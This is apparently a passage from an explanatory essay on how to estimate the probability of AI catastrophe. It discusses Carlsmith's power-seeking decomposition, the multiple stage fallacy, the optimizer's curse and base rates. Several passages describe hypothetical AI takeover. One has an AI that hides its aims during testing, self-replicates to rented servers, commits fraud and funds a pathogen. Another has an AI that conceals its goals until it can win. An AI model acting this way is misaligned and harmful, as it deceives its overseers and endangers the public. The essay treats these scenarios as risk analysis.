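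Expensive models are usually more capable, so the first pattern may reflect a better understanding of AI, or more thorough learning of what worried people have written. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports that the errors of different language models are correlated, more strongly among capable ones. In Kauk's data, estimates from models released from March 2026 onwards were closer to each other than those from older models, but no higher. The newer models could be converging on the truth or on the same training data. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates would persist if developers withheld published estimates from training, which would be a much better test than adding another hundred models.

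Chatbots could also repeat the number to people. If someone asks one about AI risk, is told "about 10%" and repeats that in a survey or an article, they add to the text that later models learn from. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. A few rounds of this might create that consensus without new evidence.

### Shared habits of thought

People who have learned to reason in the same way can share an error even if their estimates differ. Grace (2022) suspects in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who worry about AI treat any nonzero force as "arbitrarily intense". If there is some pressure to build AI systems that pursue goals, they conclude that extremely goal-directed systems will appear almost at once. If regulation can't stop every dangerous project, they consider it worthless. She calls this a weak guess and "very possibly an unfair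 diagnosis".

Feedback loops show why the habit would matter. Suppose AI makes AI research more productive, and each improvement leads to a further one that is *r* times as large. If *r* is 0.5, an initial gain eventually doubles. If *r* is 0.9, it grows tenfold, and if *r* is 1 or more, it grows without limit. The existence of a feedback loop implies only that *r* is above zero, so someone who infers unlimited growth from it has skipped the step of showing that *r* is at least 1.

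Grace also gives examples of strong incentives that had surprisingly little effect. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing around 300,000 Americans a year. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. If people can neglect or block something that valuable for a decade or more, economic pressure to build dangerous AI may be weaker than it looks.

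How much a partial obstacle helps depends on how dangerous each project is. Suppose ten projects each have an independent 2.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 25%. A regulation that stops six of them lowers the risk to about 11%, so an estimate that treated it as worthless would be a full log-odds unit too high. If each project has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the same regulation lowers the risk only from 99.9% to 94%. The people Grace criticises may therefore be reasoning correctly from a very pessimistic view of each project's risk, in which case the disagreement is about that view.

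Sceptics have a corresponding habit of assuming that AI won't later do what it can't do now. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had watched models go from struggling with arithmetic to reaching silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. The habit can distort an estimate as much as the one Grace describes. Suppose a catastrophe could happen only if AI overcomes some present limit by 2040, and would then have a 10% chance of happening. A sceptic who gives the limit a 95% chance of lasting puts the risk at 0.5%. If the evidence supports only a 60% chance of it lasting, the risk should be 4%, and the sceptic's estimate is two units too low.

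Other sceptics expect limits in how people use AI, whatever the technology can do. They predict that AI will continue to spread slowly in tasks where mistakes could do serious harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* replies with the example of a major website that released an untested update to its built-in AI, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and abused people for hours. The example shows that a company can be reckless with a product that millions use. It isn't a strong counterexample, though, because a sceptic can answer that the prediction wasn't about tasks like posting on a website, and that hospitals and power companies will adopt AI more slowly.

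### Money and reputation

Incentives can raise estimates as well as lower them. A research group that studies extinction will find it easier to raise money if its donors think extinction is likely, and someone who has given up another career for the subject has a personal stake in its importance. AI companies have at times stressed the threat their technology poses to humanity, and sceptics see this as part of an effort to make the products seem all-powerful, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). But the companies also want customers and regulators to trust them, which is a reason to sound reassuring.

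Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The warning could impress buyers with the product's power and protect the company from investors who later complain that they weren't told about the risks. It is therefore weak evidence about what Anthropic's executives believe.

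An incentive weakens a statement as evidence to the extent that the person would have made it without believing it. Suppose an employee of a risk charity would publish a high estimate with 90% probability if she believed it and 60% if she didn't. She is then only 1.5 times as likely to publish it if she believes it as if she doesn't. An employee of a company that makes AI chips might publish a high estimate with 20% probability if he believed it and 1% if he didn't, which makes him 20 times as likely to publish it if he believes it. For low estimates the incentives are reversed, so the charity employee's would be the stronger evidence. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips for AI, has condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times. His statement is weak evidence about the risk, because he would have a commercial reason to make it even if he were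 worried.

These ratios measure sincerity, and a sincere person can still be wrong. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so it is hard to explain his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value. Some supporters of faster AI development suspect a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that favours the biggest companies, and some of the groups that spread his message do have funders connected to effective altruism. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and sought advice afterwards. Even if he is entirely honest, he had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and spent years among people who discussed its arguments, so his opinion isn't independent of theirs.

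Reputation probably affects more people than money does. An academic who puts the risk at 40% in a department where everyone thinks the subject is science fiction risks sounding absurd. Someone who puts it at 0.1% at a gathering of risk specialists may seem not to have understood the arguments. Both have a reason to move towards what their peers consider normal, which lowers estimates in the department and raises them at the gathering. This might partly explain why MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than OpenAI's in Bensinger's survey, although hiring could produce the same gap. Within each group, conformity hides disagreement and makes errors more correlated.

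### Public and private estimates

Fear of ridicule may lead well-known figures to publish estimates of AI risk that are lower than what they believe. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports Coxon's complaint that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible".

Coxon had unusual access because he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he doesn't seem to have sought out people who were alarmed. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. The claim is also believable because most executives speak more carefully to reporters than to colleagues.

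Coxon's account is still one person's summary of conversations that nobody else can check, and it includes no executives' names and no numbers. Fear is also a poor guide to probability. A parent may be frightened by a 1% chance that a child is seriously ill, and an executive could honestly tell a newspaper that catastrophe is unlikely and tell a friend that he loses sleep over it. Private remarks aren't necessarily more accurate than public ones, since a person may exaggerate their worry to fit in with worried colleagues. Some executives also give high estimates in public, such as Dario Amodei's 25%.

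If an executive said 10% in public but believed 25%, the public figure would understate his belief by 1.1 log-odds units. Correcting it would bring us closer to what he believes, but that belief could itself be too high. In that case, softening the public estimate might accidentally make it more accurate.

Researchers who speak publicly under their own names often give a minimum, which is easier to defend than an estimate. The Jerusalem Post reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in a video testimonial for the nonprofit Palisade Research, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Hubinger's 10% was also a minimum. The match between the two numbers means little, because 10% is a round figure that had circulated for years. Participants in the project also said that AI companies celebrate employees who build new models more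 than those who urge caution, which would discourage worried staff from speaking. But Palisade works on AI safety, and people who think the danger is small would have had no reason to record a video for it.

Anonymous surveys should reveal any estimates that people are afraid to attach to their names. ESPAI's anonymous respondents gave a median of 10% in 2024, no higher than the minimum that Hubinger and Nanda gave openly. The OpenAI respondents in Bensinger's survey averaged 21%, a little above the 10% to 20% that Geoffrey Hinton has given in public. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the effect of anonymity, because the people, questions and deadlines all differed. People may also answer less carefully when nobody can hold them accountable. The evidence that experts hide higher estimates therefore consists mainly of Coxon's recollections and other insiders' agreement with him.

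A better test would ask the same executives the same question but protect their individual answers. Each would roll a die in private, answer "yes" if it showed a one, and otherwise say truthfully whether they put the risk above 25%. No single "yes" would then show for certain what an executive believed. If 50 of 100 executives said "yes", about 17 of those answers would be due to the die. The other 33 would come from the roughly 83 executives who answered truthfully, which means about 40% of that group put the risk above 25%. The standard error would be six percentage points, small enough to tell whether such fears are common among executives or confined to a few.

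## Breaking the risk into steps and ranking threats

Critics can check a p(doom) estimate only if its author shows how they reached it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance of one kind of catastrophe by 2070: people build AI systems whose goals differ from what their makers wanted, and these systems seek power until humanity has permanently lost control. He split this scenario into six steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them.

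Others have since estimated probabilities for the same steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland gave higher estimates for most of them. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters for their estimates, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports the medians from May 2023.

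| Step (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith | Running product | Lifland | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 75% | 58% |
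| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 90% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 80% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | | **30%** | **0.2%** |

The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

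**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)**

The 40% for disempowerment, for example, is the chance that AI disempowers humanity by 2070 if power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Someone who forgot this condition and gave a low number because such AI may never exist would be counting that doubt twice.

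In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total from about 5% to more than 10%, without saying which steps had changed. If he had become certain of the first two steps and left the others unchanged, his total would have risen to 9.9%.

Listing the steps also shows which questions people disagree on, so they can argue about those rather than the total. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, put the total at 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's 5%, yet he gave the same numbers for incentives, the difficulty of building safe systems and trillion-dollar failures. The whole gap comes from his lower probabilities that the technology will arrive by 2070 (25%), that the failures would grow into disempowerment (20%) and that disempowerment would be a catastrophe (50%).

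### How multiplying can make a risk look too small

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't reason this way at all. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he named the practice of listing the stages on the way to an outcome, assigning each a probability and multiplying them into a small number. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. The clearer mistake was the 50% for the late stages, which should have assumed that Trump had already passed the early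 ones.

A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose Silver thought there was an 80% chance that Trump was an ordinary outsider, with a 40% chance of passing each stage, and a 20% chance that he had unusually loyal voters, which would raise his chance at each stage to 90%. His overall chance of passing the first stage is then 50%. But every stage he passes is evidence that he has loyal voters. After four, the probability that he has them has risen from 20% to 87%, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%. At the start, his chance of passing all six is 11%, seven times the 1.6% you get by multiplying 50% by itself six times. I chose these inputs to fit the story. Different ones would change the size of the gap, but multiplying the first-stage chance would still understate his chance of passing all six.

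People can easily make the same mistake about AI. If AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts, then warnings have probably failed and governments have probably been slow, and both make disempowerment more likely. Carlsmith accepts that people may struggle to imagine such a world fully and to adjust their estimates for later steps enough.

Yudkowsky also argues that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can push any event towards zero by listing more stages. Six steps at 50% give 1.6%, while six at 80% give 26%. But hedging towards the middle also raises the steps that really are unlikely. Suppose a cautious person halves the log-odds of every step, which turns 90% into 75% and 10% into 25%:

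| Well-supported values of six steps | Correct product | Product after hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Six at 90% | 53% | 18% |
| Five at 90%, one at 10% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Four at 90%, two at 10% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Hedging makes the total too low only when most of the steps are likely. If Carlsmith hedged, undoing it would raise his four likelier steps and lower the two at 40%, and his total would rise only from 5.1% to 5.3%. His estimate may be too low, but hedging would explain little of the error.

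A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same end. Carlsmith calls the product of his probabilities a lower bound for this reason. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Lifland would raise his estimate from 30% to 35–40% to cover every existential catastrophe involving AI.

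There is some evidence that multiplying people's probabilities for each step gives a lower figure than their direct estimate of the overall risk. The superforecasters gave a median of 1% for the chance that all six steps would happen, but their medians for the separate steps multiply to 0.2%, which is 1.6 log-odds units lower. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave step probabilities that multiply to 44% and an overall estimate of 65%, which is 0.9 units higher. Both gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but each may have another explanation. Medians from a group don't have to multiply to the group's median for the whole, and Kokotajlo may have included catastrophes that don't follow the six steps.

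### The defence of decomposition

When the two methods disagree, the product isn't necessarily the wrong estimate. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's analysis of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defended multiplying the steps, replying that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones. He also denied looking for reasons to reject cryonics, saying he had wanted it to work and had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

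Kaufman also pointed to a use of the method that people can check. Businesses often estimate how many potential customers will buy by estimating the share who get through each stage of a sale. He says these estimates are much more accurate than guessing the final share directly. Thinking through the steps also helps with the planning fallacy, the habit of overlooking what could go wrong. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into steps "all the time".

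Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row. One commenter thought his cryonics model still had this problem. It implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also improve the chances of revival. Kaufman's first version also had too many "other" categories, which alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

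Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, so a wrong answer must come from bad inputs or from routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out. Business funnels have short stages and plenty of data for correcting the inputs. Carlsmith's steps have neither, so his result deserves much less trust than a sales forecast. A direct guess at the risk by 2070 also lacks data, and it leaves its assumptions unstated. As a partial check, Carlsmith merged his six steps into three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this doesn't test much, because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

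### Detailed stories and the burden of argument

Breaking a catastrophe into steps can make it look too unlikely, but presenting the same steps as a story can make it look too likely because of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found this mistake even among professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations, and another estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave higher estimates.

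A story about AI can work in the same way. Suppose an AI system hides its aims during testing, copies itself to rented servers, earns money through fraud and pays a laboratory to make a pathogen. Each detail helps explain how the catastrophe could happen, so the story becomes more convincing as it gets longer. But if each of the four events has a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about a 6% chance. Carlsmith had some doubt of this kind about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He thinks visions of the future like this are generally wrong.

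Soares (2022) argues the opposite in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and that survival requires many things to all go right. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

A risk estimate can depend heavily on whether its steps are framed as requirements for catastrophe or for safety. Suppose there are six requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met. If catastrophe needs all six, its probability is 26%, but if safety needs all six, the probability of catastrophe is 74%, a difference of 2.1 log-odds units.

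Even restating a single number can change how cautious it sounds. Commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger pointed out that assigning a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". The two statements are equivalent, so the restatement is no evidence that 5% is too low, but it does remind readers that a low estimate needs reasons too.

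Lifland thinks Carlsmith's framing lowers estimates because it leads people to ask whether some particular AI system will disempower humanity. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a stable state in which nobody deploys such a system, which may be hard with many developers. Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general brings in too many other issues, such as human misuse of well-behaved AI and disasters that have nothing to do with AI. He agreed that the stable state matters.

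An argument that lists many routes to catastrophe can overstate the total risk, an error that *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* names in its title. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%. If the writer chose 10% because it sounded modest, and the right figure for each is 1%, the total should have been under 10%. Unpacking a risk into its components inflates survey estimates in the same way.

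Soares's framing fits better if one uncontrolled system is enough to end human control and nobody can reverse the damage, because safety then requires every developer to succeed every time. Carlsmith's fits better if people can notice failures and repair them, because a catastrophe then requires many failures in a row. Forecasters can at least check their estimates by working out the chance of catastrophe from the list of steps it requires, and the chance of safety from the list of steps that safety requires. The two should add up to 100%.

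### Uncertainty within each step

Carlsmith could have defended a range of values for each step. His low-end values gave an overall risk of about 0.1%, and his high-end values gave about 40%. He also drew values for each step at random from a range and multiplied them to get a distribution of possible risks. This produced a somewhat narrower range, but he warns that the method misses some correlations between steps.

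Correlations between the steps can matter more than the range of probabilities for each one. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 40% or 90%, and we think the two are equally likely. Each step averages 65%, and multiplying the six averages gives 7.5%. If the steps are unrelated, 7.5% is also the average risk over all the combinations, though the median is only 4.7%. If the steps go together, because whatever makes one likely makes them all likely, the risk is either 0.4% or 53%, and the average is 27%. Multiplying the six averages would then give less than a third of the correct average risk.

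Froolow's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* uses distributions to argue that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, even though some high-risk possibilities pull up the average. In the example with unrelated steps, about two thirds of the combinations have a risk below 5%. But the average of 7.5% is the better guide to spending on precautions, for the same reason that the mean is the better guide when survey respondents disagree and nobody can tell who is right. Treating the steps as distributions therefore changes our estimate of the likely range, but it doesn't lower the overall probability of catastrophe if the steps are unrelated.

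### The optimizer's curse

Ranking AI against other threats can also make it look more dangerous than it is. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, which is called the optimizer's curse. A threat usually tops the list partly because it is dangerous and partly because someone overestimated it.

Suppose ten threats are equally dangerous, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 orders of magnitude, so the top-ranked threat will typically look about 35 times as dangerous as it is. For small risks, this is an error of roughly 3.5 log-odds units. The factor is 3.7 with two threats and about 320 with a hundred.

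The blogger titotal applied this to existential risks in a simulation with 100 threats. The threats' true dangers followed a power law, in which threats ten times as dangerous are ten times as rare. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, based on how widely experts' answers differ. The estimate for the top-ranked threat was too high by a median factor of 60,000. With ten threats, the factor was around 1,000.

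The curse inflates less certain estimates more. In another run, titotal gave the estimates for half of the threats errors of one order of magnitude, and those for the other half, the "speculative" threats, errors of two orders of magnitude. The top-ranked speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top-ranked well-understood one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. The philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war, so on these assumptions the curse could account for the whole difference.

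The factor of 60,000 depends heavily on the assumed distribution of true dangers. In the simulation, a threat picked at random has a one in 100,000 chance of posing a true risk of 1% or more, so a high estimate is nearly always a mistake. Titotal says there is no good way to determine this distribution and considers it the most likely weak point. Large risks also can't be overestimated by as much, since an estimate of a risk that is really 5% can be at most 20 times too high.

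The standard correction is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, meaning what we would expect of a typical threat before studying it. If the true risks and the errors both follow normal distributions in orders of magnitude, the rule is:

**corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)**

Here *w* is the variance of the true risks divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Suppose a typical threat has a risk of 0.01%, the true risks have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and someone puts the risk from AI at 10%:

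| Standard deviation of the error | *w* | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 0.8 | 2.5% |
| One order of magnitude | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| Two orders of magnitude | 0.2 | 0.04% |

If the prior is right, the number of threats on the list no longer matters after this correction. If all threats are equally dangerous, *w* is zero and every estimate correctly shrinks to the same value. But the result depends heavily on the prior, and choosing a prior requires base rates.

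### Was AI picked from a ranked list?

The curse inflates an estimate only if error in that estimate helped put it at the top. If a teacher picks the student with the highest mark in a test, luck probably contributed to that mark, but that luck won't carry over to a second test. Similarly, people who rank threats and then publish the top threat's original score are exposed to the curse, but someone who makes a new estimate of the risk from AI is not, even if they were asked because of the ranking.

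AI Impacts asks the researchers in ESPAI about AI because they work on it, and most of them never chose it from a list of dangers. Titotal replies that they can still inherit the error. The people who first ranked AI highly also produced the arguments and numbers that others now learn, and anyone who shares their mistaken beliefs will repeat their overestimate. To show how unstable the early rankings were, titotal notes that in 1999 Yudkowsky considered a war fought with nanotechnology the greatest threat and expected it by 2015.

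The superforecasters in the XPT are far less worried than specialists, but they also put extinction from AI well above extinction from nuclear war or engineered pathogens. If rankings were mostly noise, independent groups should often disagree about the greatest danger. With ten equally dangerous threats, two groups would agree on the top one only a tenth of the time. The agreement is some evidence that AI does rank high, but not very strong, because the superforecasters had read many of the same arguments as the specialists.

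The inherited error is larger when today's estimates share more of the original ranking's mistakes. In the example with ten equal threats, the inherited error is the full factor of 35 if the old and new errors have a correlation of 1, a factor of about 6 if the correlation is 0.5, and a factor of 2 if it is 0.2. The curse therefore probably makes some estimates of AI risk too high, but by much less than titotal's simulation would suggest, unless nearly everyone is still repeating the first rankers' mistakes.

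Correcting for the curse can overlap with the earlier adjustment for worried people entering the field, because both pull specialists' estimates towards those of a wider population. If a specialist is too worried because she absorbed an inflated ranking at university, both adjustments remove that error, and applying each in full would leave her estimate too low.

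## Base rates and the absence of past catastrophes

Forecasters facing an unfamiliar risk usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of an event in a set of similar past cases called the reference class. An insurer estimating a driver's crash risk looks at crashes among drivers in the same city, then narrows the class to people of the same age with the same type of car. According to *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, most competitive forecasters start this way rather than with a story, partly because real events have more complicated causes than stories do.

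The choice of reference class makes little difference in car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the data. For AI risk, the choice can move the estimate from well below 1% to above 50%.

### Several classes for one technology

AI is a new technology, and no technology has yet caused human extinction. People have also predicted doom from AI, and every past prediction of human extinction whose date has passed was wrong. If AI becomes better than people at everything that brings power, it will resemble the arrival of a more capable species or society, which has often gone badly for those already there. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread across Europe, and colonists took most of Australia from its inhabitants. AI might also belong with technologies that have killed many people, such as firearms and cigarettes.

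Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a reference class. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If it has never happened, the chance is 1/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every value of the true chance between 0% and 100% was equally likely. The philosopher John Norton recounts how Laplace applied it to the sunrise. Laplace counted about 1.8 million days in five thousand years of history, so by this rule the chance that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is about 1 in 1.8 million.

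The table applies the rule to AI. All the counts are invented, but a forecaster could defend numbers like these.

| Reference class | Trials | Event | Times it happened | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions of any kind | 10,000 | Extinction | 0 | 0.01% |
| Technologies that transformed the economy | 20 | Extinction | 0 | 4.5% |
| Technologies that killed over a million people | 10 | Extinction | 0 | 8% |
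| Predictions of doom | 200 | Extinction | 0 | 0.5% |
| Predictions of doom by people building the technology | 3 | Extinction | 0 | 20% |
| Arrivals of a more capable species or society | 10 | The earlier one loses control | 7 | 67% |

The estimates in the first five rows are all based on the same fact, that humanity still exists, but they differ by a factor of 2,000. Narrower reference classes give higher estimates because they contain fewer trials without a catastrophe. The estimate in the last row is also for a different event, loss of control instead of extinction.

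*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that the rule typically overestimates the chance of an unprecedented event, because it gives the event a 50% chance in the first trial. If a forecaster starts from a lower probability, *p*, the estimate after *n* trials without the event is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*). If *p* is 1%, twenty harmless technologies lower the estimate only to 0.8%. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the starting probability, which doesn't come from the reference class.

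Time makes the problem worse, because it has no natural unit to serve as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have recorded no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1 in 3. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 10 in 21, or 48%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the unit. After *T* years without the event, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is:

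**1 − 1/(1 + t/T)**

Both seismologists would now say 50%. But somebody still has to decide when the quiet period began, and for AI that decision determines the answer:

| Start of the quiet period | Years until 2026 | Chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.04% |
| First AI research workshop (1956) | 70 | 51% |
| Release of ChatGPT (2022) | 4 | 95% |

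The 95% figure is not credible. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule performs especially badly when the observation period is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. The 0.04% figure is no more credible, because there was no AI to cause a disaster for nearly all of those 200,000 years.

Laplace's rule also can't represent the view that AI is incapable of killing everyone. Under the rule, the chance that an event never happens falls to zero as the number of future trials grows without limit, a consequence that *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) describes as apparently counterintuitive. Anyone who uses the rule therefore assumes that the catastrophe is possible and will eventually happen if the trials continue.

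### How each side chooses

Sceptics tend to choose failed predictions as their reference class. An article from Human Progress groups Eliezer Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famine from overpopulation and who, according to the article, thinks he was wrong only about the dates. Ryan Briggs has pointed out that people have long predicted the end of the world, often at the hands of gods, and have always been wrong. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* mentions the reply that modern arguments may be better than older ones. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that so many expected technological apocalypses have spread through society in such similar ways that they suggest a common social pattern, but that the reasoning behind each prediction still has to be evaluated.

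A record of false alarms is weaker evidence against AI risk than sceptics sometimes think. If people predict doom whether or not there is any danger, a new prediction is not evidence either way, and our estimate of the risk should stay where it was before we heard it, rather than fall.

People worried about AI prefer to draw their base rate from the class of more capable species, or from a class of failed reassurances. In 1940 *Scientific American* published "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", an article by Harrington about the danger of a nuclear chain reaction in uranium. Five years later, atomic bombs destroyed two cities. The blog post *Don't Worry* calls the article almost too good to be true in light of current debates about AI safety. The article is an excellent example of a failed reassurance, but people remember it because it was wrong. People rarely reprint reassurances that turned out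 to be correct, so a class assembled from famous mistakes will make reassurance look less reliable than it is.

Each side assumes an answer to the main dispute when it chooses a reference class. People who class AI with electricity assume that it will remain a tool, while those who class it with *Homo sapiens* assume that it will have aims of its own and the ability to outcompete us. The researchers in Field's survey split along roughly this line.

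Philip Tetlock defends using reference classes even for events that look unique. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but a Greek exit could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction caused by AI is much less similar to any past event. They list proposed classes, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, and argue that none of them helps predict whether we will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

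They are right that no class supplies a trustworthy number. Classes can still help in checking whether a person's beliefs fit together. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 0.5% if AI turns out to be like earlier technologies and 50% if it turns out to be like a more capable species, and gives the second possibility a probability *w*. Their overall estimate should be:

**risk = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 0.5%**

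If *w* is 5%, the risk is 3%. A *w* of 19% gives 10%, and a *w* of 50% gives 25%. A person who accepts these two conditional figures and thinks there is an even chance that AI will outmatch us can't consistently put the risk at 1%. But the estimate now depends mostly on *w*, which has to come from arguments about AI rather than from history.

### What quiet years prove

The Human Progress article quotes the writer Stewart Brand, who once supported Ehrlich, asking how many years must pass without the world ending before people accept that the reason for expecting it was wrong. We can calculate the answer if the forecast is stated as a probability.

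Suppose one person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and both think the danger is the same every year from the end of 2026. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is then 0.9 to the power 5/74, or 99.3%, on the first view and 0.99 to the same power, or 99.9%, on the second. Five such years would therefore favour the 1% view by a factor of only 1.006. If we initially thought the two views equally likely, we would now give the 1% view a probability of 50.2%. It would take about 850 years without a catastrophe to favour that view by a factor of three.

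Other forecasts are easier to test:

| Forecast, with constant danger | Chance of five quiet years | Factor by which they favour "1% by 2100" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2100 | 99.3% | 1.006 |
| 10% within ten years | 94.9% | 1.05 |
| 50% within ten years | 70.7% | 1.4 |
| 95% within ten years | 22.4% | 4.5 |

Brand's question is therefore a good one to ask somebody who predicts almost certain doom within a few years. But for somebody who predicts a 10% chance within ten years, the same five years without a catastrophe add only 0.05 log-odds units to the case for the 1% view, less than the effect of most changes to a survey question's wording. The quiet years are weak evidence because both sides expected them. They don't support the worried side either, because we would expect them both if there were no danger and if a dangerous AI system would hide its aims until it was strong enough to win.

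Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence for the lower forecast if the danger grows as AI becomes more capable. Suppose the yearly danger doubles every decade and the two people still forecast 10% and 1% by 2100. Only about 0.25% of the total danger then falls in the first five years, so five years without a catastrophe favour the lower forecast by a factor of 1.0002 instead of 1.006. If the forecasts are 10% and 1% within ten years and the danger doubles every year, the factor is 1.003.

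It is plausible that the danger is rising, but a forecaster who assumes so can keep postponing the disaster without losing much credibility. Smaller accidents could help test the forecasts. Suppose the people who say 10% and 1% by 2100 agree that there will be about 100 serious AI accidents for every catastrophe, again at a constant rate. Five years without a serious accident would then favour the 1% view by a factor of 1.9, and at least one accident in that time would favour the 10% view by a factor of about eight. The hard part is that both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious accident and on the ratio of 100. The test could also miss an AI that waits for a single decisive opportunity, since it might cause no accidents before then.

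### Errors in judging unfamiliar dangers

People don't usually calculate what an uneventful past implies. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) mainly examines how they rely on intuition instead. It draws on decades of psychological experiments, most of which had nothing to do with AI, so they are better evidence for the direction of an error than for its size.

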